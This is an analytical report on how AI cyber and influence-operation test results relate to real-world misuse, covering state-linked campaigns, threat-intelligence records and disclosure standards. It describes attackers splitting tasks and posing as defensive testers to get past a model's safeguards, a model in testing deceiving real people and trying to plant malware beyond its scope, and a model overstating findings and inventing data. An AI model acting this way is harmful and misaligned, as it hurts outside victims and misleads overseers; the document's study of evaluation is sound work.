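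Järviniemi and colleagues reply that evaluators should still treat such attacks as important evidence. In the real incidents, models wrongly said that their targets were simulated, so a model saying so in a test doesn't show that it would spare a real target. They add that OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal use of its models, where the work was real. The mistake therefore does happen outside tests, though it seems to be rare in everyday work.

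How far an attack in a simulation carries over depends on how often the model would mistake a real target for a simulated one:

chance of attacking a real target = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the chance that the model calls a real target simulated, a is the chance that it attacks when it does so, and b is the chance that it attacks when it doesn't. Suppose a simulated copy suggests a is 80% and b is zero. The model will then attack 4% of real targets if s is 5%, and 56% if s is 70%. The same test result is compatible with both, because every target in the copy is simulated and the test can't measure s. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured s for any of these models in a hacking task.

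The formula also assumes that the model first decides whether the target is real and then decides whether to attack. The replays suggest that Mythos 5 may partly reverse this order, choosing to attack and then finding reasons to call the target fake. In that case, s would be highest when the model is most inclined to attack, and a more realistic test environment would change what it writes more than what it does. AISI's position therefore seems right for Mythos 5. The discount could be large or small for Astra, which correctly believed it was in a simulation and whose replays AISI considers unreliable.

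Testers could estimate s more directly by placing their own systems on the real internet, outside the stated scope, and recording whether a model attacks them and what it says about them. No outsider would be the intended victim, but the model would need some real internet access, which is how Mythos 5 reached real people and companies.

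## Misuse observed outside tests

Criminals, spies and propagandists already use AI models against real organisations and audiences. Records of this misuse provide evidence that no simulation can, because the targets have their own defences and suffer real losses when an attack works.

These records also have gaps that tests don't. Testers know how many runs failed, but investigators usually see only the attacks that somebody noticed, and they can't observe what the same attackers would have done without AI. Much of the public record consists of *threat-intelligence reports*, in which companies that sell AI models or security services describe attackers they have found. These companies have a commercial interest in how readers see the threat.

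### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors a group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to spy on technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned the accounts over the next ten days.

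The operators entered a target into software they had built around Claude. The software split the attack into small tasks, such as scanning a server or trying a stolen password, and gave them to several copies of the model. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive testing. A false story about a test also helped lead a model to attack real systems in the test runs that reached real companies, but here the attackers made up the story on purpose.

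The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If a handful means five, that is about one target in six. This rate can't be compared with a success rate on a cyber range, because the report doesn't give the number of attempts on each target. Anthropic also saw only the group's use of Claude, so it may have missed intrusions completed with other tools.

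Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second. This percentage measures activity, so it doesn't show that Claude was responsible for 80–90% of the success. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude did 86–99% of that work by time, but the attack began only after the human approved it. Humans also chose the targets and decided what data to keep.

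Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. Some passwords it claimed to have obtained didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. In a capture-the-flag task, a scoring program would immediately reject a wrong password. The spies had no such program and had to check Claude's claims themselves. Anthropic considers this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Counting the successes Claude reported would overestimate what the campaign achieved.

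### What outsiders could check

BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported widespread scepticism about Anthropic's report. Some researchers called it "made up", and others said it overstated the incident. A common complaint was that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders can use to look for the same attackers. A repost on Digitpatrox adds that Anthropic hadn't answered BleepingComputer's requests for technical information. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, says that people who want "regulatory capture" (rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain) were manipulating a US senator who had expressed alarm.

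The original report says that Anthropic notified affected organisations and shared information with authorities and industry partners. Some of them may have been able to check parts of the account, but the public can't. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes indicators for several newer campaigns. This partly answers the complaint for those campaigns, but it doesn't help anyone verify GTG-1002.

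The missing indicators justify caution, but they aren't evidence that the campaign was invented. LeCun's objection is about motive, and a company with a motive to exaggerate can still be right. The 80–90% figure deserves the most doubt because Anthropic published neither the underlying data nor a detailed method.

### What later reports measure

The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It calls its cases the most notable and novel, so they aren't a representative sample of misuse. The table compares three of them with GTG-1002.

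| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Confirmed results |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, espionage | About 30 | A handful of intrusions |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | More than 20 | Emails taken from at least eight organisations, among other thefts |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators | About 50 | Access or data theft at three organisations |
| GTG-50029, one French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 |

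Success rates can't be compared fairly across the rows, because a "target" may be an organisation the attacker only scanned or one it attacked for weeks. But people using AI models did cause real harm. The hacktivist stole political parties' donor and member records, then built a search engine that let people search by name for individuals connected to a political movement.

Anthropic says it tries to measure uplift through the speed, scale and depth of attacks. One group of criminals went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. To calculate uplift, investigators would need to know how long the same criminals would have taken without AI, which they can only judge from experience. Anthropic also warns that greater autonomy doesn't necessarily mean greater harm, because humans directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

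Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compares their activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Of these accounts, 67.3% used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, but only 6.5% used it to move deeper into a network after breaking in (*lateral movement*). The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

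Anthropic considers this rise consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous. The rise could also reflect better detection of complex attacks, because the 832 accounts include only those the company caught and could study in detail. The ratings describe the attackers and don't measure the damage they did.

The number of techniques an attacker uses can also be a misleading measure of risk. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about the same number as many medium-risk accounts. The catalogue of techniques has no entry for using a model to link the steps of an attack and decide what to do next, which was the campaign's most unusual feature.

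### How investigators attribute an attack to AI

An AI developer can read what attackers asked its model to do, but it often can't see what happened afterwards. A security company that investigates a break-in can see the damage but may have to infer that AI was involved. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers typically combine AI with traditional tools, and sometimes use different models for different parts of an operation. A single developer may therefore see only part of the operation.

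In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the group's first case of a *zero-day exploit* (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The code had many explanatory comments, a textbook style and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the attack.

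The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, so the attackers still needed a valid password. They planned to use it against many victims, but Google may have stopped them in time. The case is therefore evidence of a working attack tool and of the attackers' intentions, but not of harm to a victim.

Google's reports became more worrying during 2026. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group described productivity gains in gathering information, deceiving people and writing malware. According to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, the group's November report described a system called exploit_agent that examined software updates to find the flaws they fixed, then wrote and ran attacks without human involvement in those stages. Google distinguished this from a fully autonomous attack.

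John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly exploit known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and at much greater scale. Anthropic found that none of its cyber cases depended on an entirely novel technique, although the hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw on at least four websites. These findings do not measure how many additional attacks succeeded because of AI.

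### Grading influence operations by reach

An *influence operation* is an attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. AI makes posts and articles very easy to produce, so their number is a poor measure of the operation's effect.

Audience figures can mislead too. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) discusses the widely reported figure of 126 million Facebook users who could have seen posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation. The figure left out other platforms and didn't account for fake accounts that spread the posts. Some operations also fake their own audience. Anthropic's September report describes a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, where someone requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's account.

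Nimmo instead tracks whether a message spreads beyond the community where the operators first planted it. He calls this a *breakout*, and his scale has six categories.

| Category | How far the message has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without a breakout |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
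| Four | Mainstream media |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

Reach doesn't guarantee effect, since a politician might repeat a false story in a debate and persuade nobody. Nimmo presents the scale as a quick way to estimate potential impact, because investigators usually can't measure changes in opinion or know what the operators wanted.

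OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) placed a campaign against American technology policy and tariffs in Category One. The campaign's posts stayed on one platform, and most received little or no engagement. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) placed another operation, which promoted a supposed research institute, at the lower end of Category Three. The operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. ChatGPT wrote promotional posts but not the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI sampled 36 of those articles and found that 34 had been published elsewhere first. The category therefore describes the reach of the whole operation and does not isolate AI's contribution.

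Anthropic's GTG-54002 case shows that an operation can publish a lot of content with little visible effect. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. More than 250 fake commenting accounts promoted them. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified got little visible engagement, and it found no evidence that the material had spread beyond the network, so it rated the operation Category Two. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build an audience, so nobody knows whether it would have stayed small.

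Claude helped write scripts for a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. The operation reached Category Four because an established FM radio station with its own audience broadcast its material every day.

Companies don't always apply the scale clearly. Anthropic put a fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. Under Nimmo's definition, this would be Category Two unless some of those accounts belonged to people outside the operation.

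The scale can also miss serious harm to a small number of people. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works poorly for operations that don't need wide exposure. For example, Anthropic's September report mentions an operation that cloned an activist's account to talk to his contacts inside Iran. Such an operation could do great damage by deceiving one person, without any breakout.

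### How the record compares with test results

Both tests and field reports show that models can carry out long sequences of ordinary hacking steps, and both point to growing capability. When it announced the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic said that its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, but that it was still struck by how quickly attackers had used them at scale.

A test of a model working alone can underestimate what a skilled group can do with it. The spy group GTG-1002 used a model to get into major companies and government agencies in 2025, while Opus 4.6, released in 2026, got only halfway through AISI's simulated corporate network on average. The spies could choose among 30 targets, correct the model and take over when it got stuck.

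Attackers can also retry in ways that tests may not allow. Evasion was a relative weakness of GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's tests. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, then rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. An attacker who can retry like this doesn't need a model that evades detection on the first attempt.

The most capable models have done more harmful things in tests than in observed misuse. OpenAI's experts used Astra to build a working attack on a widely used browser, and Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity involving its Mythos or Fable models in the period its September report covers. Safeguards and restricted access may have prevented such activity, attackers may need more time, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. The evidence in the report isn't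 enough to distinguish these explanations.

Most influence operations struggle to get anyone's attention. The donation experiment avoided this problem by paying people to take part.

### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

An attack appears in the public record as AI misuse only if someone detects it, recognises that AI was involved and publishes the finding. Suppose these steps have chances of 20%, 30% and 25%. Only 1.5% of attacks would then become public. If n successful attacks took place and each had the same independent chance of becoming public, the chance of seeing no reports would be

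P(no reports) = (1 − 0.015)^n

In this invented example, the chance of seeing no reports is about 86% with 10 attacks, 22% with 100, and almost zero with 1,000. A lack of reports can therefore be good evidence against a large wave of similar attacks but poor evidence against a few.

The attacks may also all be hard to see because the attackers run the models on their own machines. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese models run this way. The developer of such a model can't read the operators' requests or ban their accounts. If the most careful attackers work this way, developers' reports will mostly describe the less careful ones.

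## How reports can state test success and real effect separately

Developers publish many of their test results in *system cards*, or model reports, which accompany a new model and describe its safety testing. A card might report that a model solved 60% of a set of hacking tasks and that the company therefore strengthened its safeguards. To judge that decision, a reader needs to know what counted as a solution, why 60% indicates danger, and whether the model affected anything real during the test. Current guidance covers how to justify a conclusion from a score much more than how to record real effects.

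### What current guidance asks for

The most detailed standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), lists 28 criteria for reporting results from question sets on chemical and biological weapons. For full credit, a report has to describe the threat behind each test, including the type of attacker, and mention major limitations such as "potential differences between measured capabilities and real-world capabilities". It also has to give the scores that would indicate a dangerous capability is present or absent, and state whether the testers chose those scores before running the test.

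Their sample text shows how briefly a report can do this. An imaginary company registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skill, because science undergraduates score 60%. The company treats a higher score as only minor evidence that the model has the skill. A reader who sees a score of 75% therefore knows the company doesn't consider it proof.

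STREAM assesses only how a test is reported, so a badly designed test can meet every criterion if the report describes it fully. None of the criteria covers effects outside the test, which is reasonable for question sets but would be a serious omission for agents with internet access.

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that testers can use the results "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Developers can demonstrate this by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. They also have to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which prevents them from showing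 only runs that support their conclusions.

The Code deals with harm under a separate commitment on serious incidents, which requires developers to report the harm, who suffered it and the chain of events that led to it. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the initial report is normally due within five days of the developer learning that its model was involved. Serious incidents and near misses are also grounds for updating the model report if they undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. This provision is the clearest link in any of these documents between a real effect and an earlier claim based on test scores. The commitment covers a model's entire lifecycle, so it seems to include a break-in during testing.

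The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on misuse risk. According to CSIS, the guidance takes a marginal-risk approach, which amounts to measuring uplift. CSIS recommends that evaluations also identify the obstacle the model removes, and the human help and physical constraints that remain.

NIST has also drafted practices for automated benchmarks and invited comments on them until 31 March 2026. NIST says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that the practices are meant to support "validity, transparency, and reproducibility". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes them as voluntary.

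An international network of government AI institutes published its own best-practice document in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026). The document doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't address how to get from a score to a claim about harm. It also excludes tests of agents, for which it refers readers to other guidance.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) provide a way to grade the step from test success to real effect in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They ask, for example, whether the test setting differs meaningfully from real use and whether evaluation awareness might affect the result. Three raters score each study's construct validity, external validity and coverage of the property being tested as reasonable, in need of caution, or insufficient. If any score is insufficient, the evidence counts as "speculative".

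One assessment of 19 studies found that none achieved high external validity. It suggests this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous abilities, because a sufficiently realistic test would be irresponsible. The studies concern loss of control rather than misuse, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

The questions are more useful than the final labels. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that a positive finding in a somewhat artificial setting can get the same "speculative" label as a study that found nothing. Their verdict on whether models understand their own situation ranges from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible", depending on how strictly the raters score. A report that gives the reasons for each score lets readers disagree with one score without rejecting the whole assessment.

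### What counts as a pass

On AISI's cyber ranges, a model passes by completing an attack. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's tests on fraud and leaks of private information, which institutes from eight countries and the European Commission ran together. In those tests, an agent passes by behaving safely. A reader comparing a 70% pass rate from each could easily misjudge which result was worrying.

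Failures in the joint exercise also had several causes. When a user asked for something harmful, the agent failed if it carried out any part of the request. When the request was harmless but a file contained a hidden malicious instruction, the agent failed if it either followed the instruction or refused the request. In some tasks with incomplete instructions, an agent failed because it couldn't operate its tools. A failure rate of 30% could therefore consist mostly of harmful actions, or mostly of needless refusals and failures to operate tools.

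The agents' tools in this exercise were synthetic, so no failure could have had the real effects the tests were about. For example, an agent that sent money to a criminal only called a program that imitated a payment. Seah and colleagues say that this made the tests less realistic but helped avoid unexpected harm. They also say that the results aren't the main focus, since the exercise was meant to improve testing methods.

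### From a score to a risk level

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three system cards from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The cards came out before the standard, so the companies couldn't have followed it. None of the cards gave an example question, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete result that would refute the company's conclusions.

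Such omissions can change what a reader concludes. In the card for its o3 model, OpenAI reported a score of 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1, which suggested that the newer model was no better. OpenAI had used a version of the test in which each question has one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

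Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts because they had answered the harder version of the virology test.

Companies turn scores into decisions by setting *thresholds*, levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. A company might say that a model has reached a threshold, that it cannot rule this out, or that, as a precaution, it is treating the model as if it has reached the threshold. These claims need different evidence, but journalists can easily report them as the same finding.

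"Treated as High as a precaution" describes a decision about safeguards. It can be the right decision even if the model later turns out to lack the capability, since extra safeguards may do much less harm than missing a real capability. The label is therefore a poor measure of danger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) includes a table of biological uplift in which one model kept its High rating although its uplift was only "modest".

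"Cannot rule out" describes the limits of the evidence. In the earlier invented example, a pass on an easy proxy raised the estimated chance that a model could do the real task from 10% to 21%. Testers could truthfully say they couldn't rule out the capability, although the model probably lacked it. They could say the same if the estimate were 90%, or if they had run no tests. The phrase is much more useful with an estimate, or at least with the test result that prevented the testers from ruling out the capability.

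A claim that a model has reached a threshold needs evidence that the model can do what the threshold describes. OpenAI made such a claim when it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. The strongest support among OpenAI's published tests is probably that the model produced a working attack on the public version of a widely used browser and took over a hardened operating system. These attacks harmed no member of the public, so the designation isn't a report of real damage.

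The evidence is less direct for biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that no single biological test plays the role that "The Last Ones" plays in cybersecurity. It discusses a test in which Anthropic's Mythos model predicted the function of genetic sequences and scored at around the 75th percentile of human experts. Anthropic called this result an "early indicator, necessary but not sufficient" for CB-2, its threshold concerning novel chemical and biological weapons.

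The high score doesn't show whether the model could help build a weapon, because that would require many other skills and materials. The phrase "not sufficient" should offer little reassurance, since it describes only what the test can't prove, and the model may have the other skills too.

Some thresholds are also too vague to test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, proposes stating how often users have to succeed. Otherwise, two companies could see one novice in 50 succeed and reach opposite conclusions.

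According to the framework, earlier assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic relied on qualitative judgement, without control groups or statistical thresholds set in advance. But McCaslin and colleagues mention a controlled trial in Anthropic's report on Claude 4. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that system cards give separate scores for people alone, the model alone and people with the model, along with uplift ratios and confidence intervals.

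### Choosing the denominator

The same events can produce very different percentages. In its July 2026 tests, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. One of those runs was GPT-5.6 Sol's, so the other nine were Mythos 5's.

| Models | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
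| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 8% is correct, but it depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs and its rate had stayed at 21%, about 26 runs would have contained an unsanctioned action. That rate is the relevant figure for anyone deciding how to test Mythos 5.

Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs (16%) doesn't give a useful rate, because one run can contain several actions. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity and were not separate incidents.

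The 21% is also uncertain. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 36%. They weren't fully independent, because some agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left for them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The zero for the other five models is weak evidence about any one of them, because a model with nine runs and no unsanctioned actions could still have a true rate of up to about 34%.

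Anthropic's first search of its records found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one for every 47,000. This ratio is not a failure rate, because the three incidents took place in six runs, the search missed a fourth incident, and the total combines different models and tasks. Few of the runs may have put the model in a comparable situation, such as one where the target had disappeared or a real company had the right name. Nobody has published the number of runs that did, but if it were 600, the six runs with incidents would be 1% of them.

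Readers can use the total of 141,006 for a different purpose, to see how widely Anthropic looked. A report should keep this *search denominator* separate from the number of runs in which the model had an opportunity to do the harmful thing.

Unclassifiable runs create a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose 60 of 100 responses pass, 30 fail, and nobody can classify the remaining 10. Seah and colleagues' formula divides by all the tasks and gives a pass rate of 60%. Leaving out those 10 would give 67%. Either figure is acceptable if the report also gives the three counts.

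### A model record

A short record for each model and test would keep the score, the real effects and the conclusion separate. The example below covers Mythos 5 in AISI's July tests.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harmful task of concern | Someone uses the model to attack a real organisation's network |
| Proxy | A multi-step attack on one of two simulated networks |
| Success criterion | Solving the challenge, for example by finding a protected piece of data |
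| Target information supplied | A prompt describing the challenge; in a number of runs, it led the model to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope |
| Scope | The simulated network, with internet access for downloading tools; no explicit ban on deceiving people or using the internet against them |
| Safeguards | Developer's filters against hacking off; safety training still in place |
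| Success rate | No figure in AISI's public summary |
| Rate of unsanctioned action | 9 of 43 runs (21%; 95% interval about 10% to 36% if runs were independent) |
| Real effects | Attempted: getting malware into a public software project and deceiving its maintainer. Achieved: fake accounts, messages to real people, and time lost by those who dealt with them. No lasting harm found |
| Intended target hit? | No, in the actions against real people; not reported for the simulated network |
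| Inference | In this setup, Mythos 5 sometimes acts against real people in order to solve a simulated task |
| What would overturn it | Repeated runs with correct prompts, separate accounts and the same internet access, in which the model never or almost never does so |

AISI's summary describes what the model did to outsiders but not how often it solved the challenge, whereas AISI's earlier reports on its ranges gave mainly success rates. Readers would need both kinds of information for the same runs to tell whether models that solve more challenges also cause more trouble.

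The inference is deliberately narrow and doesn't include a rate for ordinary use, where the filters would be on and few people would ask for an attack. It also doesn't depend on whether the model believed its targets were real. Anthropic has already changed its interpretation of similar incidents on that question.

The last field is the hardest to complete honestly. "Further research" is inadequate because it specifies no result that would count against the inference. The faulty prompts can't fully explain the behaviour, but repeating the test with correct prompts could still show a rate well below 21%.

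Testers should write "none found" for real effects only if someone looked, and should describe the search. AISI, for example, combined automated scanning of its records with manual analysis by experts. Before its search, Anthropic might have recorded "none" for its January run because nobody had checked. For a test with synthetic tools and no outside connection, "none possible" would be more accurate if the testers had verified the isolation.

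### Objections to fuller disclosure

A detailed report could help attackers. A description of how a model got past a browser's defences might be almost as useful to a criminal as the attack itself, and a biological test question can reveal which step of a procedure matters. But most of what a report records is harmless. Attackers gain little from learning that a model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, or that the testers turned off the model's filters.

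McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies remove dangerous details from the public report and give them confidentially to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which would confirm in the report that it has seen them. Similarly, under the EU's Code, the AI Office normally receives the full report and the public gets a summary.

This arrangement requires trust in the reviewer. The public can't tell whether an institute agreed with the company's conclusion just from knowing that it received the annex. It would be better if reviewers stated which fields they checked and where they disagreed. STREAM already includes a criterion for reporting notable disagreements over interpretation. Under the EU's Code, an evaluator counts as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. This standard is hard to meet because companies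 often pay their testers.

Disclosure can also expose victims. Before publishing its report, AISI notified GitHub, which helped it contact the users the model had approached. AISI's summary doesn't name the public open-source project targeted in the supply-chain attack, but news reports did. Leaving out a name may give little protection when the attack took place in public. Testers can still warn the people affected before publishing, and withhold details of any weakness until the owner has fixed it.

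Another objection is that filling in these tables takes staff time away from running tests, and companies often publish system cards on tight schedules. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample entries and found that many criteria took only a few sentences. Fields such as the proxy and success criterion can also stay the same from one model to the next. The real-effects field takes more work, because someone has to search the records of every run, which can cover many hours of activity. That work is hard to justify for a multiple-choice quiz, but testers have good reason to do it for any hacking test with an outside connection.

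Careful wording can also hide an alarming result. "No real-world harm found" accurately describes AISI's incident, but a reader who saw only that wouldn't learn that a model had invented people to vouch for its malware. Listing attempted and achieved effects separately makes such an attempt harder to miss. Averages can also hide dangerous results, so McCaslin and colleagues expect that most reports should give the maximum score as well as the mean. If a model gives 99 useless answers about a pathogen and one that works, the mean will be close to zero, but the report should describe the working answer.
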